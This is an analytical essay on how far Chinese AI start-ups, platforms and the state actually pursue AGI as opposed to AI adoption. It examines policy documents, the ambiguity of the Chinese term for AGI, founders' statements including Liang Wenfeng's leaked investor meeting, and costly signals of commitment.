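# Chinese AI firms that aim for AGI in a state that puts applications first

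## Who sets AI goals in China, and what AGI means

Several Chinese companies say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek, told investors in mid-2026 that this goal came ahead of profit, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Yet *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the main AI policy of China's cabinet, the State Council, sets targets for how widely people and firms will use AI. The original text does not contain the Chinese term for AGI (国务院, 2025).

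In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab advises anyone who wonders how seriously China takes AGI to settle first what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. The second question is easier to start with, because the bodies that shape Chinese AI control quite different things.

### The actors and what each controls

The founders of four start-ups, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), have described AGI as their goal. Each company decides what its researchers work on and whether to release its models as open weights, files of trained parameters that anyone can download and run. They are short of money and chips. DeepSeek relied for years on funding from its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. In June 2026 it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about US$7 billion), including about 20 billion yuan from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. The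 other investors included Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the state's national AI industry fund, according to 林 (2026), *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*, in a Hangzhou newspaper.

The large platforms, chiefly Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, have hundreds of millions of users, data centres and cash, which the start-ups lack. In early 2025 Alibaba committed 380 billion yuan (about US$52 billion) over three years to cloud and AI hardware, more than it had invested in the previous decade, according to *An anon asks the question*, an essay in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk. The platforms also own stakes in their rivals. According to the same essay, Alibaba has a US$1 billion stake in Moonshot, and Alibaba and Tencent together invested US$341 million in Zhipu.

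US export controls keep some of the most advanced AI chips out of China, and Huawei designs the best-known domestic substitute, the Ascend series. Huawei allotted DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to the bigger internet companies, according to leaked minutes of Liang's investor meeting reported in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

Among the state-backed laboratories, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) has AGI in its name. The Beijing city government and two national ministries backed its creation in 2020 under Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. Readers often confuse it with the older Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit institute in the same city. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds general-purpose models. These institutes answer to public backers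 and have little or no consumer business.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, coordinates the AI+ initiative. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) decides whether a chatbot may be released to the public. Baidu demonstrated its ERNIE bot in March 2023, then waited months for a licence. The CAC is both a Party and a state office, and it co-signed MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) under its Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission.

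Local governments offer cash for AI development. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward for AI model filings from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, offers 50 million yuan for foundation models.

The Party centre ranks above all of them. It consists of Xi Jinping, the Politburo and the central commissions, including a Central Science and Technology Commission under Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang. It trains no models, but it can redirect every other actor, including the private ones. Favour from the top does not guarantee lasting protection. According to ChinaTalk, Premier Li Keqiang courted Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2013, years before regulators cracked down on the company.

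### Who builds the models

Since 2023 Chinese regulators have required developers to register generative AI services before offering them to the public, and the CAC publishes the register. It is the best evidence of who builds what. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 3,739 registered tools in April 2025 and traced about 834 of them, or 22%, to an owner with state ties. Those owners include state-owned enterprises and private companies in which a state fund holds a small minority share. Even by this broad definition, nearly four-fifths of the tools belong to private owners.

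Qian's later count in *China's AI Landscape*, based on more than 6,000 records up to November 2025, similarly found that private companies had led in both building and deploying models every year since 2023. State bodies had become more active but had not caught up. China Mobile had filed three models, China Telecom five and the state-linked computing group Inspur seven.

The state bodies also build different kinds of models. PetroChina has one for geological work, which it developed with China Mobile, Huawei and the speech-technology firm iFlytek. State Grid, the electricity utility, has one for dispatching power, and after DeepSeek's breakthrough it announced that it would use DeepSeek's models to improve its own. Trivium China examined several such projects and judged that only China Mobile's came from real in-house innovation. "Secondary" describes the research institutes less well than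 the state enterprises. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates had at least 30 registrations, several of them for large foundation models, and Pengcheng National Laboratory in Shenzhen had built a model with 200 billion parameters.

The register has serious limits. It covers services open to the public, which leaves out military work and tools that companies use only internally. It records model families rather than versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry in the register of models. Trivium China counted 66 registrations for Alibaba and its affiliate Ant, against three each for DeepSeek and Moonshot, but this gap reflects Alibaba's many subsidiaries much more than the quality of its research. Local subsidies probably inflate the totals too, since some firms file where the reward is highest. These limits don't undermine the finding that private firms do most of the building,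 but the register cannot show who is ahead or who has the chips and data centres needed for training.

A company's status as "private" can also change. Under Trivium China's criteria, a company with a state investment fund among its shareholders counts as state-affiliated. DeepSeek would have counted as wholly private in April 2025, but not since the national AI fund bought in. Liang remains the largest single investor in that round, and there is no sign that the fund directs the research. Who owns a laboratory's shares is a separate question from who controls what it works on, and is much easier to look up.

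### How policy documents rank

If private firms do most of the AI development, the Chinese state exerts its influence largely through policy documents. These documents form a hierarchy, and a statement in a higher-ranking one binds more officials.

| Level | Who issues it | Example | What it gives the officials below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo readout | Party centre | Spring 2023 meeting that stressed developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the Chinese term for AGI | A direction, in a few sentences |
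| Five-Year Plan | Party Central Committee proposes, national legislature approves | 15th Plan, for 2026 to 2030 | Priorities for budgets and regulation |
| State Council opinions | The cabinet | AI+ opinions, August 2025 | Tasks and dated targets for all ministries and provinces |
| Ministry measures | One or more ministries | "AI + Manufacturing" opinions, December 2025 | Instructions for one sector |
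| Provincial and city measures | Local governments | Chongqing's AI+ plan, December 2025 | Local targets, often with subsidies |

The Politburo makes its positions public in readouts, which are short official summaries of its meetings. A Five-Year Plan is longer and more formal. According to the opening lines of the adopted text, printed in Hubei Daily's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要* (2026), the plan is based on proposals from the Party's Central Committee and is meant to set out the state's strategic intent. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China, explains that such plans shape budgets, regulatory agendas and officials' incentives for years.

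State Council opinions come next. The State Council issued the AI+ opinions as Guo Fa [2025] 11 ("Guo Fa" is short for "State Council dispatch") and addressed them to every provincial government and ministry.

Local officials raise the targets that the central government sets in such a dispatch. The State Council wanted use of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to pass 70% by 2027. Chongqing's response, 重庆市人民政府办公厅's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), cites the dispatch by number in its first sentence, then brings the 70% target forward to 2026 and adds a target of 80% for 2027. The State Council set no target for AGI, so Chongqing had none to raise.

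A policy document's rank alone can mislead, because the highest-ranking documents are also the vaguest. The 15th Five-Year Plan outranks the AI+ opinions and, unlike them, mentions AGI, in a clause about "exploring" paths towards it. But the clause sets no numerical target or deadline and puts no ministry in charge. To judge how much such a phrase matters, readers need to know both the document's rank and whether lower-level bodies have turned the phrase into funding or targets.

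### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes AGI as a hypothetical state in which computers match or exceed human skill at most or all tasks, which is close to the usual definition. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has said that AGI would perform more than 80% of human capabilities. He argued that wages make up half of world output, so AGI would create the world's largest industry. When ChinaTalk asked whether Beijing was racing for AGI, it used a much more demanding definition than Wu's, under which systems surpass people in essentially every relevant cognitive domain and are likely to arrive within years.

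Some uses of the term are even looser. A bar in Shanghai is named AGI, and the "Way to AGI" wiki, a shared collection of guides to AI tools, has drawn more than 2 million visitors. Qian concludes that for the hobbyists who use it, AGI mostly means the glamour of Western technology and the hope of quick money.

Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI well beyond human ability in all areas. It is a higher level of capability than AGI, and speakers switch between the two terms. By September 2025, Wu was calling AGI a certainty and ASI the ultimate goal.

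Recursive self-improvement is a process, and possibly a route to both. Ordinarily, people do the research that makes the next model better. Once models can write the code, design the experiments and check the results, each generation does part of the work of producing its successor, and a better successor can do more of it. Progress could speed up sharply as less human help is needed, although chip shortages or the time experiments take could hold it back. It is a matter of degree, since people may go on setting the goals long after AI does most of the labour. Liang calls the idea "self-iteration" and expects AI that has reached this stage to go on and solve robotics.

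A government that wants AI in every factory can regard AGI as a better version of the AI it already has. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement has reason to think that a lead of a few months could become decisive, and so to spend heavily before there is any product. Much of the disagreement about China's intentions is about which of these views its leaders hold, and official statements seldom make that clear.

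### One Chinese term, two meanings

The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean either AGI in the sense above or merely general-purpose AI, a system that handles many tasks where older ones each handled one. *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* can mean general, universal or all-purpose. A footnote in GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* lists three English translations in use. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used "general purpose" in the title of an interview with BIGAI's director, Zhu, *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, and noted that the term could also mean AGI.

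Official English does not settle the matter. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) uses "artificial general intelligence" for the clause in the Five-Year Plan. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* uses "general artificial intelligence" but also treats the clause as a reference to AGI.

Context often shows which meaning officials intend. They commonly pair *tongyong* with its opposite, *zhuanyong*, meaning specialised. MIIT did so in June 2025 when it told industry to plan for both general and industry-specific large models, which nobody would read as a call for human-level machines. The Politburo's use of the full term in spring 2023 looked more dramatic, but a couple of months later an article in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, explained the phrase by contrasting general-purpose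 with specialised AI. MIIT then listed the term in a funding round alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, and set a 2025 goal of data centres with just 1,024 graphics processors. ChinaTalk takes this as good evidence that the bureaucracy had understood the modest meaning, since anyone planning for human-level AI would probably have asked for far more.

There is also evidence for a more ambitious meaning of AGI. Gao Wen, who heads Pengcheng Laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in *People's Daily* in February 2025 of a transition from "weak" to "strong" AI, terms that have no everyday meaning. Beijing's city government promised in measures of May 2023 to explore new paths to AGI through embodied and brain-inspired systems, which sounds like a research programme rather than just buying chatbots. The clause in the 2026 national plan is worded similarly. But the Beijing measures also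 covered uses in medicine, finance and city management, so both meanings appear in the same document.

Because the term is ambiguous, sources disagree about when national policy first mentioned AGI. Trivium China calls the 2026 clause the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. AI Safety in China calls it the first since 2023. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* goes back to the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which contains a phrase about "data-driven" *tongyong rengong zhineng* "mathematical models and theory". According to the same article, policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term by name, although the phrase it quotes contains all six characters. In that phrase, "general" could equally describe the models, in which case the plan was calling for versatile mathematical models rather than AGI.

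Jamestown makes the strongest case that Beijing wants AGI, but the case depends on a broad definition of the term. It counts the AI+ targets for agents and foundation models as "applied AGI", so the State Council's policy qualifies as an AGI policy even though it doesn't use the word. If AGI requires human-level ability across most intellectual tasks, the same targets are for software adoption.

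## What Chinese firms say about AGI, and how to tell whether they mean it

Company founders use the term AGI as loosely as officials do, and they have more to gain from it. A founder who names AGI as the goal may be describing a research plan, or trying to win over shareholders or hire graduates. Liang Wenfeng made the fullest statement of any founder, in a meeting he meant to keep private.

### DeepSeek's four-hour meeting

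In mid-May 2026, after DeepSeek had chosen most of the backers for its first outside funding round, Liang talked to investors online for about four hours. By mid-June the news site ChainCatcher had reported that each institution got two places and that Liang spoke first and then took questions. The host asked the audience not to pass on figures or share recordings. In July a PDF of a purported transcript began to circulate on the Chinese internet, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. The state-owned financial outlet Yicai published the main points on 23 July, and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, published them in English.

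DeepSeek did not confirm the document (Feng, 2026, *Low profile, high AI ambition*, South China Morning Post, 26 July). Bloomberg had not verified it either as of 25 July (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*).

There are still good reasons to think the leaked transcript is genuine. ChainCatcher's account, which predates the leak, mentions a corporate investor who introduced himself at length and then asked several long questions, and the transcript contains a very similar speech. The newsletter writer Linas found that Liang's pricing rule matched the 545% profit margin DeepSeek had published in early 2025, though a forger could have looked up that figure. According to Fan and Li, DeepSeek also suspended a second funding round, in which it hoped to raise at least 10 billion yuan, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments.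 They also report that he had pledged, in at least one meeting with investors, to keep developing open-source models while pursuing AGI, so the central claim does not depend on the transcript. The transcript's exact wording is less reliable, because speech recognition garbled the names of several models.

Liang told the investors he had no doubt that AGI would be enormously valuable, and he did not present pursuing it as a sacrifice. Because of that value, he said, a company should raise its chance of getting there first and worry about its share later. He compared today's products to sesame seeds and AGI to a watermelon further down the road. He also expected greedy firms to fail, arguing that a company that aims to take 5% of world output will lose to a rival that settles for 1%.

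He accepted that people define AGI differently. Leaving robots aside, he wanted it to be a system that could develop the next version of itself. That goal is narrower than matching people across most intellectual tasks, and easier for a laboratory to check in-house. When asked how long AGI would take, he gave no date and said only that AGI would at least have to keep learning, as people do.

He had been saying similar things for three years. In an interview in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he said a hedge fund would set up a company to build large models because AGI was probably one of the hardest things it could do next. DeepSeek had no outside investors to impress at that point, although ChatGPT had already made the subject fashionable. ChinaTalk noticed that nobody raised the dangers of AGI in the four hours of the 2026 meeting.

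### What the other firms have said

At AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January 2026, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, explained why he is pursuing AGI. According to ChinaTalk's summary of the talk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he quoted a conversation with Kimi, his company's chatbot, to the effect that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress. This does not commit Moonshot to anything, because the statement includes no definition of AGI, date or budget.

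Most of Yang's talk was about engineering. He described a training method that doubled what a model learns from a given amount of text, and a new design that runs six to ten times faster on long tasks. He argued that both lead to stronger agents. Both techniques would be equally useful to a lab pursuing AGI and to one that wanted to sell agents cheaply.

Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, says his company has its own definition of AGI. In an interview translated in Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, he told Fang Sanwen, founder of the investment platform Xueqiu, that AGI had been the company's goal since its first day. He mentioned one common view, that AI counts as AGI once it reaches the average human level across various abilities. He thought people could probably achieve AGI as long as they defined it sensibly. That condition matters because a firm that chooses its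 own definition can also choose when it has succeeded. Zhipu's prospectus for its Hong Kong share listing was more specific and set out a five-stage theory of how large models' capabilities develop.

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, spoke at the January summit shortly after the listing. He speculated that computers' strengths in storage, programming and search might together produce superintelligence, and that AI might one day be conscious. He also warned that the gap between Chinese and American models might still be widening, and that open-source releases had let Chinese developers feel better about it than they should. That warning is awkward for the founder of a newly listed company to give, which makes the rest of his talk sound less like promotion.

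Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has gone furthest, forecasting superintelligence and making it his ultimate goal. Lin Junyang, the technical lead for the company's Qwen models, was far more modest at a panel during the January summit. In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, he describes true AGI as helping people with rare problems that nobody else has solved, an idea he borrowed from a founder of the agent company Manus. He also preferred to let AGI "evolve organically".

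The remaining firms have said less. According to Qian in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, maintains that AGI is inherently multimodal, meaning that it must handle images and sound as well as text. She also reports that ByteDance regards world models, systems that simulate how an environment responds to an action, as one path to AGI. Tencent's best-known voice is Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher. He spent much of the January panel on products, arguing that a chatbot's answer to "What should I eat today?" improves more from knowing the weather and the user's tastes than from a bigger model. Asked which company was most likely to lead the next big change in method, he named OpenAI.

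### Software first, or the physical world first

Liang described progress in AI as a staircase, on which each step uses the ones below it. Language models came first, followed by chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The step for 2026 was agents, and he gave coding agents priority over specialised ones for finance or medicine.

The next step is continual learning, which Liang explained with the example of a new employee. After two months at a company, someone told to "fetch Xiao Wang" knows who Xiao Wang is and where to look, while today's AI needs to be told every time. He said AI can beat people when it gets complete instructions, but it can't replace the employee because nobody can write down everything an employee has picked up. He admitted that no laboratory had found a method that worked well.

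A model that could keep learning would do the work of DeepSeek's own researchers, including building its successor. Liang expected this stage to arrive gradually, without a threshold, but he also expected progress to stop being linear once AI sped up AI research. Robots come last, because building them now would take a lot of data and manual work. Now Finance's *DeepSeek丨梁文鋒:公司長期目標是做AGI 不追求利潤最大化* gives the same sequence in its summary of the meeting.

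This is close to the thinking in American laboratories. Qian notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a similar cycle in January 2026, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI was aiming for AI that builds its own successor in 2028. But she mainly argues that most Chinese researchers think intelligence needs contact with the physical world before it becomes general.

In Zhang Peng's version, engineers first build a "brain" that understands language and images and can judge the physical world. They then give it hands and feet, and the model trains on the results of its actions. Qian finds pieces of this scheme across Chinese AI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence predicted that world models would become the main path to AGI in 2026. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who pioneered Chinese research on embodied AI (AI with a robot's body) in the 1980s, expects AI to learn first by talking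 with people, then by acting in virtual worlds and finally by acting in the real one. Eddie Wu argues that a fixed collection of text, however large, contains only what people have already expressed, so a system that learns from nothing else cannot get far beyond them.

An investor put much the same worry to Liang, who answered with the example of AlphaGo, the Go program, which played a move that no person had ever seen. He thought a system trained on human knowledge could therefore surpass that knowledge, though perhaps only up to some limit that nobody could yet see. The example does not settle the matter, because every game of Go ends with a winner, which shows whether the program played well, and most scientific and office work provides no such signal. Lin Junyang gave the example of drug discovery, where computer simulation is not enough and people still have to run the experiments,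 mostly by hand. Coding lies between Go and drug discovery, because a program can at least be run to see whether it works, and this may be why so many laboratories have started there.

Qian suggests that scarce chips also shape the Chinese view. Firms short of compute have an incentive to favour a theory in which robots, factories and physical data matter more, because China has plenty of those. The suspicion is reasonable, but DeepSeek doesn't fit it, because Liang named computing power as the main gap with the United States and chose the software route anyway. His view of multimodality has changed, however. Qian reports that in 2025 Liang described it as one of three paths DeepSeek had bet on. By May 2026 he was calling it a useful component outside the main line, like search.

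Other Chinese developers share parts of Liang's view of self-improvement. Yao said in January that self-learning was already happening, as a gradual evolution, and that AI had begun to write the code it needs to run. He thought progress was held back because nobody had defined the task such a system should learn to do. Lin doubted that automating AI research would need much self-learning, since training models might become a standard procedure. He also raised safety, saying that an AI that acts on its own initiative worried him more than a chatbot that says something wrong. He compared the problem to raising a child, who needs values as well as abilities. Tang expected a new paradigm within the year and wanted to measure it by the gain in intelligence per unit of resources.

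### Words that cost nothing and acts that cost something

Wu's prediction of superintelligence is weak evidence of Alibaba's commitment to it, because a firm with no interest in the subject could have made the same prediction just as easily. Better evidence is what economists call a costly signal, here an act that a firm would be unlikely to take unless it was committed to its stated goal. Revenue, products, research choices, the use of staff and chips, and publications can all provide such signals, although most acts turn out to have a commercial explanation as well.

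DeepSeek's low prices would suit a shrewd low-cost supplier as well as a laboratory devoted to AGI. Liang told investors that the company charges enough for a server to earn back its purchase price in ten months. If the server lasts five years, it earns about six times what it cost. He believed that demand hardly reacted to price around these levels, so that charging double would nearly double revenue, and he recalled that staff cheered in the company chat group when he cut one model's price to a quarter. If he is right about demand, DeepSeek is giving up a great deal of money. But a sixfold return is already generous, and the low price protects the business. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and sell access to them. Liang said that outsiders could not match his costs, but if he charged much more, they could undercut him.

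DeepSeek's neglect of consumers is harder to explain away. When its chatbot became popular in early 2025, Liang made no serious effort to turn the users into a business, and at one point the company considered closing its consumer products, according to ChinaTalk. The big internet companies were competing hard for those users. Liang also said that the paid service for businesses ran without sales staff or even customer support. But LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* reports that DeepSeek had begun hiring for agent products and wanted people who knew Claude Code and Manus, two popular agents. Such products could fit into Liang's staircase, but a company that was turning commercial would hire the same people.

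The research a firm refuses to do may be the best evidence of whether it means what it says about AGI. Liang ruled out video generation, 3D generation and world models. He called video a good business but said DeepSeek would not enter it because it did nothing to raise the level of intelligence. A company short of chips might have skipped video anyway, so a shortage may partly explain the decision. Alibaba does the opposite. Lin told the summit that Qwen covers text, images, speech and several smaller services, partly because Alibaba's cloud customers want many different things.

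Zhipu set aside successful research earlier, according to Tang. In 2019 his laboratory was doing well internationally in graph neural networks and knowledge graphs, two ways of teaching machines about connections between things. It paused both to work on large models, three years before ChatGPT made them an obvious bet. Tang told this story himself, after the company had gone public, but the early date counts in his favour.

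How a firm uses its chips and staff should be the most direct test of whether it is serious about AGI. Lin said that American companies had perhaps ten to a hundred times more compute and put a large part of it into next-generation research, while serving customers took up the vast majority of his. That leaves little compute for superintelligence, whatever Wu intends. Yao saw similar caution among researchers. He said Chinese teams are confident about methods that others have already proven but hesitate over long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knows whether the work will succeed.

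DeepSeek does better on this test, but less clearly than its reputation suggests. ChinaTalk reports that assigned tasks take up no more than half of employees' time and that researchers choose what to do with the rest. Few product companies would allow that. Yet Liang also said that about half of his core researchers were labelling data, which means painstakingly preparing examples for a model to learn from. This work improves the current generation of agents. He also said that continual learning, the problem he considers most important, needs hardly any chips or dedicated staff. He compared it to drawing lots, which anyone may try. That is plausible, since nobody yet has a good idea for solving the problem. It also means that outsiders cannot measure DeepSeek's commitment to continual learning by counting the chips it uses.

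Published work does the least to distinguish the firms. DeepSeek has released all its models since R1 under a licence that lets anyone use them commercially, but Alibaba has been releasing Qwen models since August 2023, and Zhipu and Moonshot publish theirs too. Releasing models wins a firm users and goodwill whether or not it aims for AGI. A firm's choice of research topics is better evidence of its aims. LabIndex lists DeepSeek projects that larger companies were unlikely to try, including the Prover series on formal verification (checking proofs by machine), which had no obvious mass market.

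| Firm | Acts that cost it something | What points the other way | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Refused video generation; let consumer products drift; gives researchers free time | Preparing a share listing; hiring for agent products | The AGI goal is credible and affects daily decisions |
| Zhipu | Paused two successful research fields in 2019 | Serves state customers; now centres on coding, which sells | Credible at the start, harder to judge since the listing |
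| Moonshot | Published work on training methods and model design | The same work makes agents cheaper | Undecided |
| Alibaba | Very large spending on data centres | The spending also serves cloud customers, who use most of the Qwen team's compute | The talk goes well beyond the evidence |
| ByteDance | Research on world models | Fights for consumers with its own chatbot, Doubao | Undecided |
| Tencent | Research on world models | Yao's priorities are user context and in-house tools | Products come first |
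| MiniMax | Little that a commercial firm would avoid | Peers regard it as purely commercial | Its stated goal is a poor guide to its work |

### Reasons to exaggerate

Share listings are the most obvious motive for talking about AGI. Qian notes that Zhang Peng described his loop of brain, hands and feedback shortly before Zhipu went public. MiniMax listed in Hong Kong at about the same time, and Fan and Li report that DeepSeek may file for a listing as soon as this year. Investors don't seem to have minded that DeepSeek's founder, Liang, puts research before profit. Sinocism (2026) estimates DeepSeek's value before its first funding round at about 367.5 billion yuan, and only weeks later the company wanted at least 480 billion, roughly 30% more, for its second. Telling investors that AGI comes first may therefore have been a good sales pitch. Liang also reassured them that if progress stopped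 altogether, selling access to existing models could probably support a listed company.

However, Liang made these remarks in private, and their publication helped stop a funding round. A founder using AGI to promote his shares would have had less reason to object to the publication.

Recruitment gives a founder another reason to talk about AGI. In July 2024 Liang said that solving the world's hardest problems attracts the best talent, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. In the 2026 meeting he said that keeping the team together was DeepSeek's only core interest, and that the vision of AGI held the team together and gave DeepSeek an advantage over companies that had only a product to offer. Although this motive is self-interested, a recruitment pitch is harder to fake than a speech to shareholders, because researchers know what they work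 on every day and many could find a job elsewhere. A laboratory that hired them for AGI and gave them advertising software would soon lose them. Liang was worried enough about departures to regard the share options that came with the funding round as a major relief.

Fashion is the weakest motive for talking about AGI and probably the most common. By January 2026 a university and a newly listed company could put AGI in the name of a summit and attract many of their competitors as speakers. Qian adds that some speakers want to match the state's language or stand out from their rivals. Taking part in such an event is very weak evidence of how a firm spends its money.

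### The case of MiniMax

MiniMax is the hardest firm to classify. Qian writes that its Chinese peers widely see it as purely commercial, with no ambition to build AGI. But in February 2026 MiniMax claimed that AI was already writing 80% of the new code its developers accepted into the company's shared software. Under the theory that prevails in American laboratories, and in Liang's version too, AI that writes the code for better AI is an early stage of recursive self-improvement, the main route to AGI.

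The figure has a simpler explanation than an ambition to build AGI. Writing software is expensive, AI makes it cheaper, and any software company would want the saving, whatever it believes about AGI. The claim also advertises a product, because MiniMax is among the firms investing heavily in coding agents. Qian does not think that MiniMax was hiding anything. Its peers may still have misjudged it, since Yan does talk about AGI and a company can sell products to pay for a larger aim.

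MiniMax's 80% figure for code also doesn't mean that AI does 80% of the research. People may still choose the experiments, decide which results to trust and correct the model's mistakes, and much of any program is routine. Yao told the January panel that Claude, Anthropic's model, could already write 95% of the code for its own project, but he still thought the limits of the underlying models kept the effect from feeling dramatic. MiniMax's figure comes from the company itself and is best read as evidence that it uses AI heavily in its engineering, which doesn't show that each MiniMax model is speeding up the next.

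The same thing happens in the state sector. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute published research on a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds this data straight back into training. The institute called this a "self-evolving closed loop" and claimed that the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian points out that neither the institute nor MiniMax used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement. The institute described its work in the language of the state's AI+ targets, and MiniMax wrote briefly of being near "infinite agent scaling".

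Ranking Chinese firms by their statements would therefore put Alibaba near the top and MiniMax near the bottom, and would probably be wrong about both. Alibaba's statements about superintelligence are more ambitious than the research its model team has the resources to do. MiniMax has a modest reputation but does work that an American laboratory would count as a step towards AGI. Since a useful coding tool and the start of self-improvement look the same from outside, whether research gets faster is better evidence. Liang told investors that two or three months between model versions was a comfortable pace, and that DeepSeek now wanted each model to be useful to its own developers first. If that interval shrank, or each version improved more on the last, while the number of researchers and chips stayed roughly the same, that would be a much stronger sign of self-improvement than the share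 of code that AI writes.

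## What the Chinese state has made a priority

Officials can mention AGI in a document as easily as founders can mention it in a speech, so state policy should be judged in much the same way, by what the state commits along with the words. By that test, Beijing has committed far more to the use of AI than to AGI. Johnson, who wrote the Jamestown Foundation article on AGI in Beijing's strategy, disagrees and argues that AGI is already one of the Party's top priorities. He prints many of the Chinese phrases he relies on, so readers can check his interpretations.

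### Mention, support and mobilisation

A state can give a goal one of three degrees of priority: mention, support or mobilisation. A goal that is only mentioned appears in an official document, but no official has to act on it. Support adds money, a target or a task for a particular agency. In mobilisation, the central leadership makes the goal a national project and directs ministries, laboratories and companies towards it, even when they would rather do something else.

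Beijing's policy on AGI contains nothing comparable to its mobilisation for semiconductors. According to the Taiwanese news site UDN, Xi Jinping told officials at a Politburo study session on 25 April 2025 to master high-end chips and basic software through the "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制), the Party's name for concentrating national resources on a chosen technology. Rebecca Arcesati's *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a comment for the Berlin think tank MERICS, cites a Bloomberg report that the government plans up to 500 billion yuan (about €60 billion) in extra subsidies for chip companies. Beijing also limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chip after Washington had agreed to its sale, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Chinese AI developers badly need computing power, so this was a real sacrifice to support the domestic chip industry.

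### The 2017 plan and the local programmes

The State Council's 2017 national AI plan contains the ambiguous phrase about "data-driven" *tongyong rengong zhineng* models and theory. Johnson also relies on a second passage, which calls for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". The Chinese word is *fanhua* (泛化), the machine-learning term for a model's ability to handle examples that were not in its training data. A spam filter that catches a new kind of spam generalises well, but it is not AGI. "Generalization" and "general intelligence" look related in English, but *fanhua* and *tongyong* are different words in Chinese. The 2017 plan therefore mentions AGI at most once. Qian, who takes the later references to AGI seriously, thinks *tongyong rengong zhineng* could safely be read as general-purpose AI in 2017.

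In October 2018 Xi held the first of two Politburo study sessions on AI. He urged scientists to venture into "uncharted zones" and achieve breakthroughs in theory, methods, tools and systems. Johnson acknowledges that Xi did not use the term AGI but believes the speech presupposed AGI ambitions. That is too much to infer, because a government that wanted only better machine vision and speech recognition would also want its own original theory.

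Local governments were the first to commit resources to AGI by name. In measures issued in May 2023, the Beijing city government promised to pool computing power from several cloud providers, create open training datasets and fund research on large-model algorithms. It also planned platforms for evaluating AGI, along with operating systems and compilers for large models. Johnson calls this the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. Most of this support is what any chatbot developer needs. Only the clause on embodied and brain-inspired systems concerned research beyond the models of the day.

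Other places used the term more loosely. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a *tongyong rengong zhineng* "innovation application" competition that attracted more than 120 companies, and days later Anhui province co-hosted another for more than 300 teams. Both look like ordinary efforts to attract investment under a fashionable name, and some of Anhui's largest subsidies went to winning projects that settled in the province.

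Shanghai's programme of April 2025 is more like a research agenda. The city's industry authority divided AGI into five subfields: embodied, scientific, spatial and brain-inspired intelligence, and group intelligence, the study of what many agents can do together. The phrase in the Chinese title that Johnson translates as "challenge and leadership" probably refers to a common scheme in which officials publish a list of problems and teams compete to solve them. Johnson's citation dates the notice to 21 April, four days before Xi's second Politburo session, so Shanghai officials were not responding to Xi's speech, though they may have known what was coming. Johnson nonetheless takes the overlap between the programme and the session as a sign that the Party now thought AGI attainable.

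The state also funds AGI research at the national level. In January 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main state funder of basic research, published a guide that *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes as a guide for AGI research. Its authors, who work with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), quote a part that calls for realistic simulations in which many AI agents interact, and for ways to check whether the simulated data are reliable. They take this as proof of state backing for the "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people that Song-Chun Zhu's institutes are building with Wuhan as its test bed. The quoted passage does not mention the Wuhan project, but it does show that the state was willing to fund a kind of research that Zhu regards as a route to AGI.

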